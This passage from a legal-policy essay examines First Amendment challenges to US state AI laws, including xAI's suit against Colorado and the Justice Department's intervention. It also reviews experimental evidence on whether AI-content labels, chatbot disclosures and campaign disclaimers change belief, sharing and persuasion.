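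xAI argues that the terms "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination" are too vague, according to *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* in Mealey's. xAI also argues that unclear terms invite arbitrary enforcement because only the attorney general enforces the act. The act defines the first two terms at some length, but the third is more vulnerable. It appears in an exemption for systems that a company uses to increase diversity or "redress historical discrimination", with no indication of how far back the history goes or who decides. The attorney general could fix much of this vagueness by issuing rules before enforcement begins.

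The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, the first time the federal government had entered a lawsuit against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026). Justice Department (2026) relies on equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination by the state, and does not adopt xAI's speech or vagueness claims. It alleges that the act makes companies discriminate to avoid unequal outcomes, and that the diversity exemption permits discrimination outright. A ruling on that ground would not address when a state can require disclosure.

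Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, then agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court ruled on an injunction, which xAI would request after Weiser finished writing rules. Weiser and Governor Jared Polis had both expressed doubts about the act, and the legislature had already delayed it, most recently to June 30. AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) refers to a pause in enforcement by the federal court and to a compromise bill, SB 26-189. A replacement law could most safely keep the notice to applicants, because it doesn't depend on the disputed definition of discrimination and requires a company to disclose only its own conduct.

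### The December 2025 executive order

The Justice Department's move followed an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025. The order told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws, including any that may violate the First Amendment by compelling AI developers or users to disclose or report information. It also created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. The Commerce Department's list was due by March 11, 2026, but Cooper and colleagues found in late April that it had not appeared.

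The order doesn't invalidate any state disclosure requirement or explain which ones violate the First Amendment. Courts decide that, and they owe the president's opinion no deference. The order also doesn't reject disclosure in general, since it calls for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

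This may help explain why the Justice Department left the compelled speech claim in Colorado to xAI. The federal government itself requires many disclosures, from cigarette warnings to investor reports, and often defends them under *Zauderer*. If it persuaded a court that companies have a nearly absolute right to withhold facts about their products, it would undermine its own rules.

A national standard would spare companies from following different rules in each state, but the First Amendment also restricts Congress and federal agencies. House members from both parties have introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules for the training data of high-impact models. If that bill became law, a developer could challenge it with the same arguments xAI is now making against California.

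## What evidence is there that AI labels work?

Judge Bernal thought evidence might eventually decide the xAI case, and it might also decide challenges to most AI label laws that face *Central Hudson* or a stricter test. Experiments suggest that people can tell fairly well from a label where a picture came from, but that labels lower belief in fakes only a little and do almost nothing to make an argument less persuasive.

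### What a state has to prove

A state needs the least evidence under *Zauderer*: none if deception is obvious, as in *Milavetz*, but more than the hypothetical problem in *NIFLA*.

The stricter *Central Hudson* test requires a state to show that the harm is real and that its rule will reduce it to a material degree. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), the Court struck down Florida's ban on accountants soliciting clients in person because the state had no studies, or even anecdotes, to support it. The evidence doesn't have to be perfect. In *Florida Bar v. Went For It* (1995), the Court upheld a limit on lawyers' letters to accident victims, relying partly on surveys, and said states could also rely on research from elsewhere and common sense.

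Courts applying strict scrutiny may give little weight to small effects. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California cited psychological studies to defend a ban on selling violent video games to children. The Court found that the studies showed only correlation, and that the effects were small and no different from those of cartoons. Experiments on AI labels usually assign people to groups at random, so they can show causation, but many of the effects are also small.

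The result also depends on the purpose the state gives for the label. When the D.C. Circuit struck down the first picture warnings for cigarettes in 2012, it judged them against the goal of reducing smoking. The FDA had estimated that they would lower the smoking rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, an effect it couldn't distinguish from zero. For the picture warnings that the Fifth Circuit upheld in 2024, the FDA said its goal was to improve public understanding of the health effects of smoking, and it tested whether people learned anything.

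A legislature could claim only that AI labels will inform people. But *Amestoy* held that consumer curiosity alone doesn't justify requiring a label on milk, so in commercial cases courts may give the least weight to informing people, which is what labels do best. A state will usually want to claim that its label also prevents deception, which is harder to prove.

### Belief and sharing

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans one social media post each, with one of several labels or none. Every post contained an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. In the first of two experiments, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, which would put the typical viewer of a labeled post at about the 44th percentile of people who saw no label. The label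 "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations. In the second experiment, a label that combined "AI-generated" with a warning that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34.

The plain AI label barely affected what people said they would do with the post. Their willingness to share it fell by 0.04 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.07 in the other, and neither drop was statistically significant. But viewers rated the AI label clearly better than a "False" label at explaining how the image was made.

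A state can rely on this study if it wants to inform viewers, but the study offers little support for using labels to stop fakes from spreading. Challengers can point out that each person saw only one post, that some missed the small banner, and that the experiments took place in late 2023, when fewer people knew about generative AI. Wittenberg and colleagues also warn that labels may become less effective as people see more of them.

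The label "manipulated" affected belief more than "AI-generated" did, but it is harder for legislatures to defend. A speaker can more easily object that the state is making them criticize their own message, whereas "AI-generated" is easy to defend as a plain fact.

Some studies do not find even this modest effect on belief. *It Works When It Works* reports two experiments in which AI labels on political images changed where people thought the images came from but not whether they believed them. The Debrief describes a study of science posts in which an AI label made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible.

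### What labels do to true claims and unlabeled fakes

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested AI labels on 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Participants saw true and false claims, some illustrated with AI-generated images and some with human-made ones. They correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9 percent of the time when the images were labeled and 82.1 percent of the time when they weren't. But labels also made people doubt true claims illustrated with AI images. People who saw labels on some posts were also more likely to believe false claims with human-made images.

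The researchers also calculated how well people told true claims from false ones overall. For each person, they converted the shares of true and false claims accepted to standard scores, then subtracted the score for false claims from the score for true ones. A result of zero means the person did no better than guessing. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

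This is probably the most useful result for someone challenging a label meant to prevent deception, because the labels left people slightly worse at judging what was true. The state can answer that the experiment used equal numbers of true and false claims, whereas a law limited to realistic fakes of candidates would rarely put a label on a true claim. The state can't give that answer for a law like SB 942, which covers AI-generated pictures whether or not they mislead anyone.

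Labels may also make unlabeled fakes more believable. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts each, half with real news photographs and half with AI-made or AI-altered images. For two of the three groups, half of the AI images carried a label. Labels lowered belief in the events shown by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The label "AI-generated" worked as well as "Misleading". In the groups that saw labels, belief in unlabeled images rose by about 0.02.

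Most of that rise seems to have come from the real photographs, which people were right to trust. The rise for unlabeled fakes was about 0.01, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. If the effects stayed the same size, unlabeled fakes would have to outnumber labeled ones by about eight to one before the extra trust in unlabeled fakes outweighed the lost trust in labeled ones. That could happen if most fakes come from small providers or lose their marks.

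Other studies differ on the size of this side effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 respondents, found that labeling only some images made the rest seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall change, because people who had seen labels became more suspicious of pictures in general, which canceled out the extra trust.

Challengers could use these findings against California's and Washington's exemptions for small providers. The states could reply that the effect is small and that the remedy is to cover more providers, but that would burden more speakers.

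### Do readers take "AI-generated" to mean "false"?

Under *Zauderer*, a challenger may try to show that the label "AI-generated" misleads readers, as the word "known" did in the glyphosate case. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments on news headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered people's ratings of a headline's accuracy and their willingness to share it by 2.66 percentage points, while a "False" label lowered them by 9.33 points. So readers didn't treat the two labels as equivalent, which helps the state. But the AI label hurt headlines whether they were true or false, and whether people or AI had written them.

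The second experiment explained why. Participants who read that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft didn't mark the headline down. Participants did mark it down if they read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, or if they got no explanation. Without an explanation, people apparently assume that no human was involved.

This is a serious problem for New York's FAIR News Act. If an editor checks and partly rewrites an AI draft, a label saying the story was "substantially created" by AI may be true, but many readers will take it to mean that no editor worked on the story. A publisher could argue that the state is forcing it to mislead its readers. New York could answer that the publisher is free to add "and checked by our editors", much as Judge Rakoff told retailers they could explain their prices.

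Adding detail to AI labels seems to do little harm. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) found that more detailed labels on AI images seemed more transparent to users and didn't reduce engagement. But according to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), researchers still know little about how to connect a disclosure to the part of an image that AI altered. If AI added only an envelope of cash to a photograph, a voter would need to know that the envelope was the part added.

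### Persuasion

Labels perform worst on arguments that persuade people without containing anything false. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, well within the margin of error, although 94.6 percent of those who saw the AI label believed it.

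An earlier review, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes more mixed results, including an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label named AI as the author. Gallegos and colleagues instead measured whether arguments changed people's minds, which is closer to the harm a legislature would worry about. They chose issues on which few people had firm views, so a label had a good chance of making a difference.

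A state that defends a label as protection against AI propaganda would therefore struggle under *Central Hudson*. It could still argue that voters are entitled to know who or what wrote a message. Challengers can also propose that the state publish its own warnings about AI persuasion, which would compel nobody to speak. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) combined 32 estimates from several experiments and found that brief warnings of this kind reduced the effect of AI persuasion. Under strict scrutiny, the availability of this alternative would count against a mandate. The judge in the Hawaii case treated voter education as a possible alternative to that state's ban.

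### Who pays for a campaign disclaimer?

Before the 2024 election, Scott Brennen and colleagues at New York University showed about 1,000 people ads for fictional county commission candidates, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. Each ad carried Michigan's required label, Florida's, or none. As Brennen explained in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), the labels lowered viewers' opinions of the candidate who used AI, but only slightly, partly because many viewers never noticed them.

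In attack advertisements, a label made viewers think less of the attacker but didn't change their opinion of the candidate under attack, which surprised the researchers. This is a problem for a state that wants to protect the reputations of people in deepfakes, because the label hurt the attacker who complied without helping the victim. The state could argue that the penalty discourages deceptive attacks, but it would then be admitting that the label works by burdening lawful speech, as challengers claim.

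Michigan's label says that someone "manipulated" the video and doesn't mention AI. Brennen found that viewers who saw it mostly assumed it meant ordinary video editing. This hardly matters if Michigan wants to warn viewers that an event never happened, but the label would fail if the aim were to tell them that AI was used.

A study for the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, whose members make campaign advertisements, tested two versions of a mock advertisement for a mayoral candidate, one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions and one without AI. *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, in Campaigns & Elections, reports that approval fell sharply when an AI disclaimer appeared, even on the version without AI. The consultants present this as a penalty for honesty, but the disclaimer said that AI had "manipulated or generated"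 the advertisement, which gives viewers who believe it a reason to trust the advertisement less. A more neutral "made with AI" label might reduce approval less.

The same study found that many viewers missed the disclaimer in small type, while larger type reduced trust. A legislature choosing a type size therefore has to balance visibility against the burden on speakers. Testing several sizes would give it the evidence that San Francisco lacked for its large soda warning.

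### Commercial advertisements

Studies differ on whether AI labels make product advertisements less effective. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* describes an analysis of eight studies, including data from Meta, in which disclosing AI use lowered click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points. People assumed that the advertiser had made little effort and that the product was poor. The effect was stronger for handmade goods. TV Technology's *Study* reports that MediaScience, an ad-testing company, tried four kinds of AI label on video advertisements and found that all four made viewers more aware of the AI and none hurt performance.

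Whether or not labels reduce sales, both sides could use the finding. If labels drive customers away, advertisers can argue that New York's synthetic performer law makes them disparage their own products, but the state can reply that customers evidently care about the information. If labels have no effect on sales, the burden on advertisers is light, but the state has less evidence that anyone needs the labels. The first result is a greater threat to the law, because it means customers judged the product by a fact about the advertisement.

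### Chatbot notices and reminders

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Of those who saw a label identifying it as AI, 97.8 percent remembered the label afterward, but the label did not measurably change how much the chatbot persuaded them. Support for the policy rose by 13.1 points with the label and 12.6 points without it, and the results rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. The label also made little or no difference to how warmly people felt toward the chatbot or how manipulative they thought it was.

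*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested 2,610 people with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. A banner identifying the chatbot as AI, visible throughout the conversation, changed none of their perceptions of it. Banners that warned about flattery made the chatbot seem less objective, but they did little to stop people from accepting its advice and didn't reduce their sense that it understood and cared for them.

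A state defending a single notice can cite the 97.8 percent figure to show that the message gets through, which may be enough under *Zauderer*. The findings are worse for Washington's repeated reminders, because a company can argue that if a permanent banner doesn't affect users, an hourly line of text won't either. But these experiments didn't test children who had talked to the same companion for months, the situation that most worries legislators. Washington could fund a study of that group before a company sues.

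The same research suggests that a more specific disclosure might work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that telling people about the chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion. A company knows whether it instructed its chatbot to promote something, so a law could require it to disclose that as a fact. Requiring a warning that the chatbot flatters people would be legally riskier, because companies could dispute whether it does.

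States have some evidence of the harm that reminders about talking to a chatbot are meant to reduce. Stanford University (2026) reports that Character.AI users with few offline relationships felt lonelier after seeking emotional support from chatbots. Whether reminders help is much less clear. Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University reviewed the question in a commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Laestadius told *The Independent* that the evidence "does not currently support" the idea that people who remember they are talking to a chatbot become less attached to it.

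Campos-Castillo added that people may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip. If so, reminding users that it isn't human could encourage them to reveal more about themselves, which would work against a law meant to protect their privacy.

The two researchers also argue that reminders could distress lonely users and, in the most extreme cases, contribute to suicidal thoughts, according to University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They point to the final message of a young person who died by suicide, which expressed a wish to join the chatbot. One message can't show that reminders cause such thoughts, and the commentary did not test the claim in an experiment. The researchers call for studies of reminders' effects and the best wording (Michigan State University, 2026). A company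 could still cite the commentary to argue that the state chose a schedule for reminders without knowing whether it was safe.

### Do speakers comply, and can a state tell?

Most experiments assume that the label is present and correct, but the people most willing to deceive are the least likely to add one. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) reports that campaigns are using more generative AI and finds evidence that they don't disclose it. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, write that poor transparency about disclosures in political advertisements makes it hard to know how much AI campaigns use. According to *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), studies have found that engagement can fall when a post carries an AI label, which could discourage even honest speakers from disclosing.

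Evidence of widespread noncompliance would help challengers argue that a mandate burdens honest speakers without stopping dishonest ones. A state could reply that the solution is better enforcement, but enforcement depends on being able to identify AI content.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues explain that several platforms read hidden metadata in the C2PA format, an industry standard that records a file's origin and editing history. The record carries a cryptographic signature, so software can detect tampering. But a screenshot creates a new file without the metadata, and platforms that don't support the standard may strip it from the original. California's coming rule against stripping such data applies to platforms, so it won't stop users from taking screenshots. A watermark in the pixels is more likely to survive a screenshot. Metadata is easy to remove, which weakens California's claim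 that its marks will expose deception, but the marks can still help people prove where their own pictures came from.

Detectors look for statistical traces of AI generation in unmarked files. They often perform poorly on images from generators they weren't trained on, and small changes to a picture can make them misclassify it. Even a fairly accurate detector wrongly flags many pictures when most of them are real. Suppose 500 of 10,000 campaign pictures are AI-generated, and a detector catches 90 percent of those but also flags 5 percent of the real ones. It will correctly flag 450 pictures and wrongly flag 475, so more than half of the flagged pictures will be real.

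A regulator could sensibly use such a tool to decide which campaigns to ask for their original files, but not as proof of a violation. Wrong labels also do harm. Readers in Altay and Gilardi's first experiment trusted human-written headlines less when they carried an AI label. If a state made platforms label whatever a detector flagged, a photographer with a genuine picture could object that the label is false, and the state could not rely on *Zauderer* to defend it.
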